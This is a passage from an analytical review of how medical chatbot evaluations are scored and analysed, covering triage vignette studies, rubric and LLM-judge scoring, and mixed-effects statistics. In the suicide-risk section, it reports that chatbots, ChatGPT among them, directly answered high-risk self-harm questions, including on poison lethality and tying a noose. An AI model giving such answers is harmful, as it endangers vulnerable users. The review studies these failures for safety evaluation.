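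A physician who worked on the later replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not share this view of the case. The patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues question whether the emergency department was the only defensible answer. They also point out that the symptoms-only version omits the measurements but keeps the emergency label. The label is easier to dispute in that version because much of the argument for it rests on the measurements. ChatGPT Health got the symptoms-only version "wrong" in 15 of 16 responses.

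One dissenting physician does not overturn the judgement of three, and both sides were defending their own papers. But if the original raters had made asthma an edge case, as they did appendicitis, the emergency row would have contained only diabetic ketoacidosis, and the under-triage rate would have been 5 of 32 responses (15.6%) instead of 51.6%.

Clinicians disagree about urgency in ordinary practice too. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses assigned the same urgency level as physicians to 53.1% of patients, a kappa of 0.42. ChatGPT 4o matched the physicians in 76.1% of cases, a kappa of 0.69. Because the physicians were the reference standard, a chatbot that shared their mistakes would have been scored as correct, so these figures do not show that ChatGPT was better at triage than the nurses.

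Researchers can check a real patient's triage level against what happened next, but a vignette has no outcome to check. They can make the reference answers more reliable by recruiting raters from outside the team, or by dropping cases on which experts cannot agree. Xiao and colleagues dropped ten candidate questions for that reason. Dropping such cases makes the scoring cleaner, but it also removes some of the ambiguous problems on which a chatbot might give bad advice.

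### Exact matching, rubrics and LLM judges

Machine-learning researchers often have too many answers for specialists to read, so they use cheaper methods.

The simplest method is exact matching, in which a program compares the model's chosen letter with an answer key. It costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time, but it records only the chosen option and omits any warning or qualification that came with it. Clinical researchers sometimes use exact matching too. Ramaswamy and colleagues made ChatGPT Health choose a letter from A to D, so they could take all 960 outcomes directly from the answers. Their physicians rated the cases, and the researchers used the letter instead of a rating of the advice.

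HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores free-text replies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries. Each of the 5,000 conversations has its own rubric, a list of criteria that physicians wrote. Each criterion adds points for something a good reply should contain or subtracts points for something it should not. An LLM judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the net points divided by the highest total available.

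Because HealthBench adds up points, a reply's strengths can make up for a dangerous failure. Suppose a rubric offers 10 points for telling the patient to go to hospital at once and 20 points for other useful content. A reply that includes all the other content but not the advice to go to hospital would score 67%, unless the rubric also deducted points for the omission. Under Xiao and colleagues' rule, the same reply would fail. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that models' worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower than their average.

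A rubric breaks a vague question ("is this a good answer?") into smaller ones, but physicians still disagree about those. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians, each on whether one reply met one criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases overall and in 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others, since the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts.

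Missing information made more difference. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when a conversation left out context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% when only the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% when nothing was. Physicians apparently find it easier to agree on how a chatbot should handle an open medical question than on what it should do when the patient has not said enough. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, found something similar in the chatbots' replies. Its physicians had most trouble agreeing on plausible answers that left things implicit, such as when the patient should seek emergency care.

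These disagreements limit what an LLM judge can achieve, because researchers check the judge against physicians. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1's verdicts had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' verdicts, while physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite a separate evaluation in which agreement was 0.47 for a jury of LLM judges, slightly above the 0.43 that clinicians reached among themselves. They attribute the difference to LLMs being more consistent and warn against treating it as better judgement, a caution that also applies to the three physicians in the triage study.

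Written criteria help LLM judges score answers more as physicians do. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), an LLM judge's scores correlated weakly with physicians' scores (0.26) when it had no rubric. With a rubric, the correlation rose to 0.54, which is still too weak to determine whether a particular answer was safe.

A rubric written for one country can also be wrong in another. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan. Their changes included replacing foreign emergency numbers with Japan's 119 and rewriting criteria that assumed drugs or guidelines from elsewhere. They then scored 18 models with both the adapted rubrics and a plain machine translation. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same, but the verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria they had modified, compared with 7.3% when the same answers were scored a second time.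 A developer choosing between models might never notice the problem, but the translated rubrics would mislead a Japanese hospital that wanted to know which answers were wrong.

The Japanese study also shows how much agreement depends on the task. Two physicians who independently judged the same replies agreed on 75.6% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.51, well below the figures Xiao and colleagues reported. Their raters were two specialists in one field who had practised together, which probably explains part of the gap. The LLM judge in the Japanese study had a kappa of 0.70 against the verdicts that physicians had settled after review. This higher kappa doesn't mean the judge was more reliable than the physicians, because settled verdicts contain fewer stray errors than one person's opinion.

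### The dispute over forced answers

In the ChatGPT Health study, each message included instructions for the chatbot to rely only on the information provided, explain its answer in at most 150 words, choose one letter and state its confidence. One of the journal's reviewers objected that real patients do not write like this, and suggested letting the chatbot answer freely and sorting its answers into the four levels afterwards.

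In the published *Peer Review File*, the authors defended the forced-choice format on the grounds that it gave reproducible results and left less room for subjective interpretation. They added that the standard wording let them isolate the effect of details such as the patient's race, which differences in writing style might otherwise have obscured. They conceded that a forced choice might suppress hedging and that they had tried no other wording.

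Their defence works well for comparisons between variants, because both groups of messages used the same format. It works less well for the 51.6% under-triage rate, which has no comparison group and so includes any effect the format had.

According to Medical Economics, OpenAI objected that a single triage verdict from a single prompt did not reflect the normal use of a product built for follow-up questions. In a statement to Healthcare Brew, OpenAI's Brianna Bower called the study "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". Neither outlet reported any data from OpenAI showing that the product did better in conversation.

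### The same cases in four formats

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much the evaluation format mattered. The current version of their paper, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reports two studies and makes a narrower claim than earlier versions.

In the first, they wrote their own asthma case and changed only whether the model chose a letter or answered in free text. They ran each format 25 times on each of five models. When choosing a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended emergency care, GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 runs (16%) and Gemini 3 Flash in 6 (24%). In free text, all three recommended it every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in every run of both formats.

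The pattern did not fully hold for the original study's asthma case. The team sent the 16 symptoms-only messages about asthma, with their original wording, to two of the models. GPT-5.2, which had done badly with forced letters, chose the emergency department all 16 times, while Claude Opus, which had made no errors before, chose it only 7 times. On the matching messages about diabetic ketoacidosis, Claude Opus chose the emergency department all eight times without the anchoring remark but only once in eight with it. Forcing a letter can cause failures, but which model fails depends on the case.

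The second study used the basic version of all 60 original vignettes, with no anchoring remark or access barrier. Six models answered them in four formats. An LLM rewrote each vignette as an ordinary patient's message, which was meant to keep the same facts. A physician compared every rewrite with its source, and the team replaced eight that had changed the urgency or the content. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, sorted the free-text answers into the original four levels, and the team averaged their results.

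| Format | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, with a forced letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Patient-style message, answered in free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Original wording without the answer instructions, answered in free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style message, with a forced letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six percentage points, but emergency under-triage varied threefold. The two patient-style formats used identical patient descriptions, yet under-triage was 50.0% when the chatbot answered in free text and 20.8% when it had to choose a letter. This is the reverse of the asthma experiment, in which the forced letters produced the failures. Researchers therefore cannot correct for the format by assuming that a forced choice always makes chatbots look worse.

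The emergency column is based on the same two conditions as the original figure. With the original prompt, all eight failures came from the symptoms-only asthma case. The models chose the emergency department for that case in 4 of 12 responses to the original prompt, in 2 of 12 with the patient-style message and a letter, and almost never in free text. Most responses to this case failed in every format, so either the models share a weakness or the reference standard is too strict.

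The 16.7% and ChatGPT Health's 51.6% are also not directly comparable, so they don't show that the other models were three times as safe. ChatGPT Health's figure covers 16 variants of each vignette, whereas the replication used only the basic version of each of four vignettes. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of those four. Even that result makes it look safer than it was across the variants, because the basic version was the only one of the 16 symptoms-only asthma messages for which it recommended the emergency department.

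### What the free-text "misses" contained

The judges rated every free-text answer that they counted as a missed emergency one level too low, at "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". The answers usually advised faster care than that. For the symptoms-only case of diabetic ketoacidosis, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or could not be taken. For asthma without test results, the advice was to get care within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department.

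The four-level scale had no level for same-day care, so the judges put these answers in the next level down. Xiao and colleagues' five-level scale includes one. On that scale, the answers would still count as under-triage if the patient needed an emergency department, but readers could see that the advice meant a delay of hours rather than a day or two.

The judges also had to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if things changed. Xiao and colleagues gave their physicians a similar rule, and some such rule is necessary because a line about going to hospital if symptoms get worse can make almost any answer look safe. But here the rule discarded a lot of advice. Using a keyword search, Fraile Navarro and colleagues estimated that 60% of free-text answers made more urgent care depend on information the model did not have. On the four emergency vignettes, 34 of 48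 answers did so. A patient with ketoacidosis who followed the advice to test for ketones would probably end up in hospital, even though the answer was scored as a miss, but a patient who had no test strips and skipped the rest of the sentence might not.

To check the judges, the team had a physician rate 24 answers without seeing the judges' labels. The team deliberately included many difficult answers. The two judges had disagreed on 11 of the 24 (46%), compared with 11.5% of all answers to the patient-style messages. The physician gave usable ratings for 23 answers and rated 20 of those as clinically safe.

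The physician then reviewed 15 of the disputed answers again, judging separately what each one recommended and what the patient ought to do. The physician agreed with at least one judge about what the answer recommended in all 15 cases, but chose a level of care within the original study's accepted range in only 6. So the judges had mostly read the answers correctly, and the larger disagreement was between clinicians over the right level of care. The sample was small and hand-picked, and only one physician reviewed it, so we can't estimate from it how often the original reference standard was wrong, but it does show that better judges would not have settled the dispute.

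### What the replication leaves open

Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI did not offer it in Australia, where they work. They tested the six models through APIs, without any instructions and safeguards that OpenAI may have added to ChatGPT Health. Their results show that format affects this kind of measurement, but not how much of ChatGPT Health's error rate came from the format.

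The models also gave a new answer in each format. When a model writes "be seen today" in free text but picks the emergency department when it has to give a letter, it may have judged the case differently, or the judges may have lost information when they converted the text to a level of urgency. The design cannot separate these two explanations. Researchers could better distinguish them by scoring the same answer both ways. The original study's responses contain an explanation as well as a letter, so a physician could read the explanations with the letters hidden and record what each one would lead a patient to do.

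The replication supports part of OpenAI's objection. In free text, 37% of answers included at least one direct question to the patient, which the original prompt had ruled out. But none of the four formats let the patient reply, so the study provides no evidence that a conversation would have ended with better advice. A user may also act on the first answer.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test in which researchers write the patient's replies in advance, so every model that asks about ketones gets the same reading. CARE-Bench already reveals its cases in stages, but its patients do not respond to the model's questions. Models tested on CARE-Bench usually failed to ask for more information when they should have, so the results give OpenAI's argument only limited support.

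## Regression models and repeated answers

In the peer-review file for the ChatGPT Health study in *Nature Medicine*, the third reviewer was largely satisfied with the revised version but still objected that most of the variations had hardly changed the chatbot's advice, so the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times".

The 960 answers are not statistically independent, because knowing one can help to predict another. A reader of the first few answers about the asthma patient could have predicted most of the rest, since nearly all of them advised waiting a day or two. A pollster who asked one voter the same question sixteen times would have a similar problem.

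The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of chance. The usual formula treats every answer as new information. If repeated answers resemble one another, the formula gives a standard error that is too small, so the confidence interval is too narrow.

### Cases, variants and runs

Suppose that a researcher puts J cases to a chatbot, writes K variants of each case and runs each variant R times. The answers can differ for three reasons:

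- Some cases are harder than others, as asthma was for ChatGPT Health.
- Variants of a case contain different details, such as a relative's reassurance, and a detail may change the advice.
- A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same message can get different answers in two runs.

If the cases and variants are random samples, the squared standard error of the overall average is:

(case variance / J) + (variant variance / JK) + (run variance / JKR)

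Extra runs reduce only the last term, and extra variants reduce the last two. To reduce all three, the researcher has to add cases.

The triage study ran each of the 16 variants of a vignette only once, so nobody can separate the effects of wording from chance. Thirteen of the 16 asthma messages with test results led to under-triage. The other three may have contained some detail that prompted better advice, or the chatbot may have answered them better by chance. Repeating some of the messages would have helped to tell these explanations apart, but it would have been laborious. Five team members were collecting the answers through the website, and ten runs of every message would have meant 9,600 conversations.

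### The mixed-effects model

Clinical researchers usually handle answers that resemble one another with a mixed-effects logistic regression:

logit P(y_ij = 1) = β0 + β·x_ij + u_j

Here y_ij is 1 if the outcome occurred in answer i to case j, for example if the chatbot under-triaged the patient, and 0 if it did not. P is the probability of that outcome. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, log(P / (1 − P)). A probability must lie between 0 and 1, but the logarithm of the odds can take any value, so researchers can add effects on that scale without producing an impossible probability.

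The term β0 is the starting level for a typical case with every factor at its baseline setting. The list x_ij describes the message's features. For instance, one entry is 1 if the relative's remark is present and 0 if it is absent. Each number in β is the effect of one of those features.

The last term, u_j, is the effect of case j. It is high for a case that the chatbot often gets wrong, such as the asthma patient, and low for one that it nearly always gets right. Researchers assume that these case effects follow a bell curve centred on zero and estimate its spread. Statisticians call u_j a random effect, the numbers in β fixed effects, and a model with both kinds a mixed model.

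Including u_j can change a conclusion. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether the confidence score that ChatGPT Health gave with each answer was associated with accuracy. Confidence averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, a difference that looked highly significant. When they added a random effect for each vignette, the association was no longer significant. The chatbot seems to have given slightly higher confidence scores on easier cases, but its scores did not clearly distinguish right from wrong answers to the same case.

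The team concluded that the confidence score was not informative, but a score that tracked difficulty could still help users, who don't know whether their own case is easy. A better reason to ignore this score is that a three-point gap is too small to act on.

The basic model gives each case its own starting level but assumes that a feature such as the remark has the same effect on the log-odds in every case. In the replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, the remark sharply changed Claude Opus's advice about ketoacidosis, while in the original study it barely changed the advice in other cases. Researchers can let the effect vary by adding a "random slope", a separate adjustment to β for each case. Without one, the confidence interval for β may be too narrow for claims about untested cases.

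### How much 64 emergency answers can tell us

The headline under-triage rate of 51.6% comes from four emergency vignettes, each with 16 answers:

| Vignette | Under-triaged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 | 81.2% |
| Asthma, symptoms and history only | 15 of 16 | 93.8% |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 | 31.2% |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms and history only | 0 of 16 | 0% |

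The counts come from the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, but the calculation that follows is not the team's own. If all 64 answers were independent, the standard error would be:

√(0.516 × 0.484 / 64) ≈ 0.062, or 6.2 percentage points

That gives a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 64%.

Now treat the four vignettes as the sample. Their rates have a standard deviation of 43.7 points, and dividing by the square root of four gives a standard error of 21.9 points. The design effect is the ratio of the two squared standard errors:

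design effect = (21.9 / 6.2)² ≈ 12

effective sample size = 64 / 12 ≈ 5

The 64 answers give about as much information on how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies as five independent answers would. Survey statisticians often write the design effect as 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per vignette and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for identical ones. With 16 answers per vignette, a design effect of 12 implies a ρ of about 0.75.

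Even an effective sample size of five is too high, because the four vignettes describe only two patients, each with and without test results. If the two patients are treated as the sample, the standard error rises to 35.9 points and the effective sample size falls to about two. That standard error is only a rough estimate because it is based on so few cases.

The larger errors apply only to claims about emergencies in general. For the narrower claim that ChatGPT Health under-triaged these particular vignettes at about this rate in January 2026, the differences between vignettes don't matter. The only uncertainty is how much the result would change if the team tested the same vignettes again.

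| Claim | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| These four vignettes, if tested again | 4.1 points | 44% to 60% |
| 64 independent emergencies | 6.2 points | 39% to 64% |
| Emergencies in general, from four vignettes | 21.9 points | Everything from 0% to 100% |
| Emergencies in general, from two scenarios | 35.9 points | Everything from 0% to 100% |

The 6.2-point figure is therefore too large for a claim about these vignettes and far too small for a claim about emergencies in general. The larger errors also depend on the assumption that the cases were a random sample, but the team chose them.

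Comparisons between variants are less affected by this problem because each vignette appears equally often on both sides, so its difficulty largely cancels out.

### Odds ratios and the relative's remark

The study's clearest result on changes in advice concerned the relative's reassuring remark. In edge cases, the advice shifted from its baseline in 8 of 240 answers without the remark and 32 of 240 with it, a difference of 10 percentage points.

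The same result looks different as an odds ratio. Without the remark, 8 answers shifted and 232 did not, so the odds of a shift were 8/232, or 0.034. With it, the odds were 32/208, or 0.154. Dividing the second odds by the first gives a crude odds ratio of 4.5. The mixed-effects regression gave 11.7, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6.

The crude ratio compares averages across all 30 edge vignettes, while the regression estimates how much the remark changes the odds within a single vignette. When some vignettes shift easily and others rarely do, the crude ratio is closer to 1 than the regression estimate.

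An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the remark multiplies the odds of a shift by 12 in all 30 vignettes. In 25 of them the advice is firm, and the chance of a shift rises from 0.1% to 1.2%. In the other five the advice is finely balanced, and the chance rises from 20% to 75%. The average chance across all 30 rises from 3.4% to 13.5%. The odds ratio calculated from those averages is only 4.4, compared with 12 within each vignette.

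Shifts were four times as common with the remark, but the odds ratio was 11.7, which readers often take to mean "11.7 times as likely". This misreading exaggerates the effect more when the outcome is common. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 9.4 for the effect of adding test results and other objective data on accuracy in clear cases. Accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.9%, which makes correct answers about 1.4 times as common.

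The team's definition of a shift makes the effect of the remark look slightly bigger than it was. They compared each answer with the one that ChatGPT Health gave to the basic version of the same vignette, which described a white man with no remark and no access barrier. The 240 answers without the remark include the 30 answers to the basic versions, which can't differ from themselves. Leaving those out raises the shift rate without the remark from 3.3% to 3.8% (8 of 210). The team also ran each basic version only once, so some of the shifts may be random variation.

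The direction of the shifts matters more, because the remark was meant to test whether reassurance from relatives leads the chatbot to recommend less urgent care. According to the revised abstract quoted in the peer-review file, "the majority of shifts" went that way, but that majority was 21 of 40. Eight of the 40 shifts happened without the remark, so anywhere from 13 to 21 of the 32 that happened with it could have been towards less urgent care.

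The remark clearly made advice in edge cases less stable. The evidence that it made the advice less cautious is weak, and the practical effect was small, since only 3 of the 480 edge-case answers recommended less urgent care than the physicians would accept. In clear cases, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark (15 of 112 answers) than without it (20 of 112), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

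### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

Among clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, the regression gave an odds ratio of 1.96 for under-triage of Black patients compared with white patients (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 7.53). The result is not statistically significant because the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference.

The interval also includes many values that would matter greatly. The best estimate is that the odds of under-triage were nearly twice as high for Black patients, but they could have been about half as high, the same, or more than seven times as high.

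One of the journal's reviewers nevertheless described the "lack of effect of race and gender" as notable. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the wide interval reflected "sparse events rather than demonstrated equity". They were right, but in the revised discussion quoted in the same file they wrote that ChatGPT Health showed "resistance to sociodemographic biases", a claim the data don't support.

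To show that a chatbot treats two groups equally, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide in advance how large a difference would matter, for example an odds ratio below 0.8 or above 1.25. They claim equal treatment only if the whole confidence interval lies between those limits. The triage study's interval is much too wide to pass.

Sending the same messages about more invented patients of each race might not narrow it much. All 35 failures in this comparison came from five of the 14 vignettes, and 33 of them came from three. The other nine vignettes had no failures for either group, so they provide very little evidence about whether race changes the advice. The team would have needed more cases that ChatGPT Health sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

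The conclusion about the chatbot's confidence scores has the same weakness. Within the same vignette, the odds ratio for each 10-point increase in confidence was 0.78, with an interval of 0.39 to 1.54, which is too wide to show that confidence is uninformative.

### Correcting for several tests

The team planned eight tests in advance, including the comparisons for the remark and for race. It tested each of the four factors twice, once for its effect on under-triage in clear cases and once for its effect on shifts in edge cases.

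Each test produces a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the factor had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If none of the factors had any effect and the tests were independent, eight tests would produce at least one significant result about 34% of the time.

The Holm correction guards against this. Researchers put the p-values in order, multiply the smallest by eight, the next by seven, and so on. They stop at the first result whose multiplied p-value is not below 0.05, and treat it and all the remaining results as non-significant.

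In the triage study, the remark's effect in edge cases had the smallest p-value, which stayed below 0.001 after the correction. The next smallest was 0.109, for the remark's effect in clear cases. Multiplied by seven, it came to 0.76, so the procedure stopped there. The race result was not significant even before the correction (p = 0.325).

The correction covers only the eight planned tests. The team added other tests in response to the reviewers, including the analyses of objective data and confidence, and labelled them exploratory. A surprising result from these added tests is a reason to run another study.

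### What a hundred runs can reveal

Ramaswamy and colleagues ran each message once. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 questions about suicide, ranging from requests for statistics to requests for instructions, and ran each one 100 times. Thirteen psychiatrists and clinical psychologists rated how likely a direct answer was to help someone harm themselves, and the team sorted the questions into five levels of risk by average rating.

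In October 2024 the researchers put every question to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro through cloud services, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. This produced 9,000 responses. Two team members coded each response as direct if it gave specific information that answered the question, or non-direct if it refused, deflected or stayed general.

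Petrova (2025) reports in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini never directly answered very-high-risk questions. ChatGPT and Claude always answered very-low-risk questions directly, while Gemini did so only 25% of the time. For high-risk questions, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. ChatGPT answered low-risk questions directly slightly less often (73%) than high-risk ones. It often did not directly answer requests for help, such as a question about online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts.

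Asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly can show whether it gives a bad answer consistently or only by chance. In Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?* (2025), McBain says that ChatGPT answered a question about the lethality of poisons 100% of the time. If the team had asked only once, OpenAI could have said that the answer was a chance result.

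Repetition can also uncover rare failures. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 3% of runs, a single run will probably not show it, but 100 runs have about a 95% chance of including at least one such answer. If 100 runs produce no failure, researchers can be fairly confident that the true rate for that question is below about 3%.

At such low rates, scoring errors start to matter. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, the team's follow-up (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026), reports direct answers from Gemini in 3 of 100 runs of one very-high-risk question. The LLM judge in that study disagreed with human coders on 3.7% of the responses they checked, so someone would need to read those three answers before treating them as safety failures.

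### What a hundred runs cannot add

The 9,000 responses still came from only 30 questions. According to the list published with the follow-up, five questions were high-risk, five were low-risk and four were very-low-risk. ChatGPT's 78% on high-risk questions is therefore based on 500 answers to five questions.

Suppose that a chatbot always answered four of those questions directly and never the fifth. Its average rate of direct answers would be 80%. The standard error would be 1.8 percentage points if the 500 answers were treated as independent, but 20 points if the five questions were treated as the sample. This example is extreme, but in about 85% of the follow-up's combinations of question, chatbot and means of access, the share of direct answers was either at most 5% or at least 95%. After the first few runs of such a question, further runs add little information.

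McBain and colleagues compared the chatbots on the 30 questions using a mixed-effects logistic regression. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) report in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* that Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice ChatGPT's (odds ratio 2.01, 95% confidence interval 1.71 to 2.37), and Gemini's were about a tenth of ChatGPT's (0.09, interval 0.08 to 0.11). The intervals are narrow because the team asked all three chatbots the same questions and repeated each question many times.

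The confidence intervals are probably too narrow for a claim about suicide-related questions in general. Claude's overall odds of answering directly were twice ChatGPT's, yet ChatGPT answered the high-risk questions directly more often. McBain also told 404 Media that ChatGPT was the only one of the three that would readily explain how to tie a noose. The difference between the chatbots depended on the question, so a different set of 30 questions could have produced a quite different odds ratio.

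The comparison between levels of risk is weaker still, because each question belongs to only one level. The team found no statistically significant difference between the very-low-risk questions and the low-, medium- or high-risk ones, and concluded that the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish the intermediate levels. As with race in the triage study, a non-significant result can't establish this, because there may have been too few questions at each level to detect a difference. ChatGPT's rates of 73% and 78% are better evidence, though they also come from only ten questions.

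More runs and more chatbots do not solve the problem. The follow-up collected 30,000 responses to the same questions, yet its odds ratio for low-risk compared with very-low-risk questions was 3.63, with an interval of 0.08 to 170.22. Elbarbary and colleagues call the 2025 study "the most methodologically robust evidence to date" among those they reviewed and stress its 9,000 responses. The repetition is a strength, but a study with 300 questions and ten runs of each would have collected the same number of responses from each chatbot and provided much more evidence about how chatbots handle the subject.

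### Error bars in machine learning

For years, machine-learning researchers commonly published benchmark scores with no measure of uncertainty. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic set out a remedy using methods that statisticians in other fields already knew well. Miller treated the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a larger, unseen population, so a model's score has a standard error even if researchers have run every question.

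Some benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage, so the answers resemble one another, as do answers to variants of a vignette. Miller recommended clustered standard errors, which account for this resemblance, and found that they could be more than three times as large as naive ones on popular benchmarks. In the triage study, clustering increases the standard errors for the emergency vignettes by about as much. To compare two models, Miller recommended averaging the differences between their scores on each question, so that the difficulty of the questions cancels out. Miller also separated the variation between questions from the randomness of a model's answers, and noted that repeated sampling reduces only the randomness.

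Miller's formulas work best with plenty of data. For the four emergency vignettes, the clustered formula gives a standard error of 18.9 points, lower than the 21.9 points calculated above, because it does not correct for the small number of clusters. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the usual standard errors when samples are large. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) showed that intervals based on the theorem tend to be too narrow for small benchmarks, and recommended other methods.

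A perfect score shows the problem most clearly. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 32 responses about stroke. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the chatbot could never fail. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, puts the failure rate for these messages between 0% and about 11%, even if we treat the 32 answers as independent.

In *HiBayES* (2025), Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute went further towards the clinical approach by proposing hierarchical models for AI evaluations, including those with fewer than 20 data points. A hierarchical model, which is closely related to a mixed-effects model, groups answers by question and questions into broader groups, and estimates the variation at each level. When a group contains few questions, the model pulls that group's estimate towards the overall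 average, so one lucky or unlucky result has less influence. They fit the models with Bayesian methods, which combine the data with explicit starting assumptions. With very few cases, those assumptions can affect the estimates considerably, so researchers need to check whether the estimates change under other reasonable assumptions.

Researchers can also use repeated runs to measure consistency. Suppose a model answers 95% of a benchmark's questions correctly on a single try, but when researchers run every question ten times and give credit only if all ten answers are right, its score falls to 80%.

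If the model failed the same few questions every time, the stricter rule would hardly change its score. A fall of that size would mean that the model sometimes fails questions it can also answer correctly. Clinical studies rarely report this kind of figure, although it would be useful for triage. A chatbot that always misses the same tenth of emergency conditions has the same average as one that misses each condition a tenth of the time, but a developer would have to fix them in different ways.

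### Methods that have crossed between the fields

Some researchers already combine the two traditions. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) tested OLMo-2-32b, a fully open model. Clinicians created and validated the scoring guide, 43 practising therapists and trainees volunteered, and the researchers analysed the results with mixed-effects models. They found that the model became less likely to invite further conversation as a user gave more signs of suicidal thoughts, contrary to clinical best practice. Because the model is open, other researchers can investigate why.

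Clinical researchers have also borrowed from machine learning. McBain and colleagues had people code 9,000 responses in 2025, but for the 30,000 in the follow-up they used an LLM judge and checked a sample by hand. Their 30 questions have become something like a benchmark. *Beyond Simulations* reused them to compare Ash, a mental health chatbot, with several GPT models, again with 100 runs of each question and an LLM judge.

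Studies that borrow epidemiology's questions don't always borrow its statistical methods. *Beyond Simulations* used chi-squared tests to compare the chatbots' shares of direct responses at each level of risk, or Fisher's exact test when the expected counts were small. Both tests treat every response as independent. With 100 runs of each question, a difference on a single question can therefore make the chatbots look significantly different across a whole level of risk.

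## Establishing which system was tested

Other people can use a study of a chatbot's answers only if they know which system produced them, however good the analysis is. Epidemiologists have the same concern about exposures, the things whose effects they study, such as a drug or a diet. They try to define an exposure precisely enough for another researcher to recognise it, for example "took 20 mg of the drug every day for a year". "Asked ChatGPT" is too vague to meet that standard, as is "ate healthily".

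### Versions of treatment

Researchers who study cause and effect call the outcome a person would have under exposure a the potential outcome, written Y(a). To connect potential outcomes with real data, they assume that anyone who actually had exposure a shows the outcome Y(a). This assumption, known as consistency, only makes sense if each person has one definite outcome under each exposure.

One label can cover several treatments with different effects. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers continue for at least three months, others stop sooner, and some also use formula. The baby's weight at three months may depend on which of these happens, so "starting breastfeeding" has no single effect on it. According to *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, unrecognised "versions of treatment" like these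 make effect estimates unstable.

*Versions of Treatment* (Lundberg, 2019) discusses a paper in which the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán asks whether water kills. Fresh water doesn't, but water from London's Broad Street pump spread cholera in 1854. Hernán advises specifying the treatment in more and more detail until no vagueness that matters is left.

Several systems may answer under one chatbot's product name. The measured failure rate is then an average of their rates, weighted by the share of messages each one handles. Suppose a company runs a small model that misses 30% of emergencies and a large one that misses 10%. If each handles half of the messages, the measured rate will be about 20%. If the company sends 80% of messages to the small model during a busy week, the rate will be 26%, although neither model has changed.

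VanderWeele and Hernán describe settings in which researchers can ignore multiple versions without drawing wrong conclusions. The 20% in the example correctly describes how often users met a failure that week, but it becomes misleading when someone applies it to a different week or attributes it to one of the models.

Comparisons between variants of a vignette are safer if the same mixture of versions answers both variants. That may not hold if the company chooses a model based on the message's content. For example, messages with laboratory results might go to a different model from those without. The laboratory results would still have changed the product's advice, but researchers would be wrong to conclude that a single model had weighed the evidence differently.

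### What one name can cover

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) lists the layers between a user's message and the answer. The table below draws mainly on that list.

| Layer | In the app | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | The user picks a product or model name at most | The researcher names a model, sometimes a dated snapshot |
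| Hidden instructions | The company adds its own, often unpublished | Usually none unless the researcher adds them |
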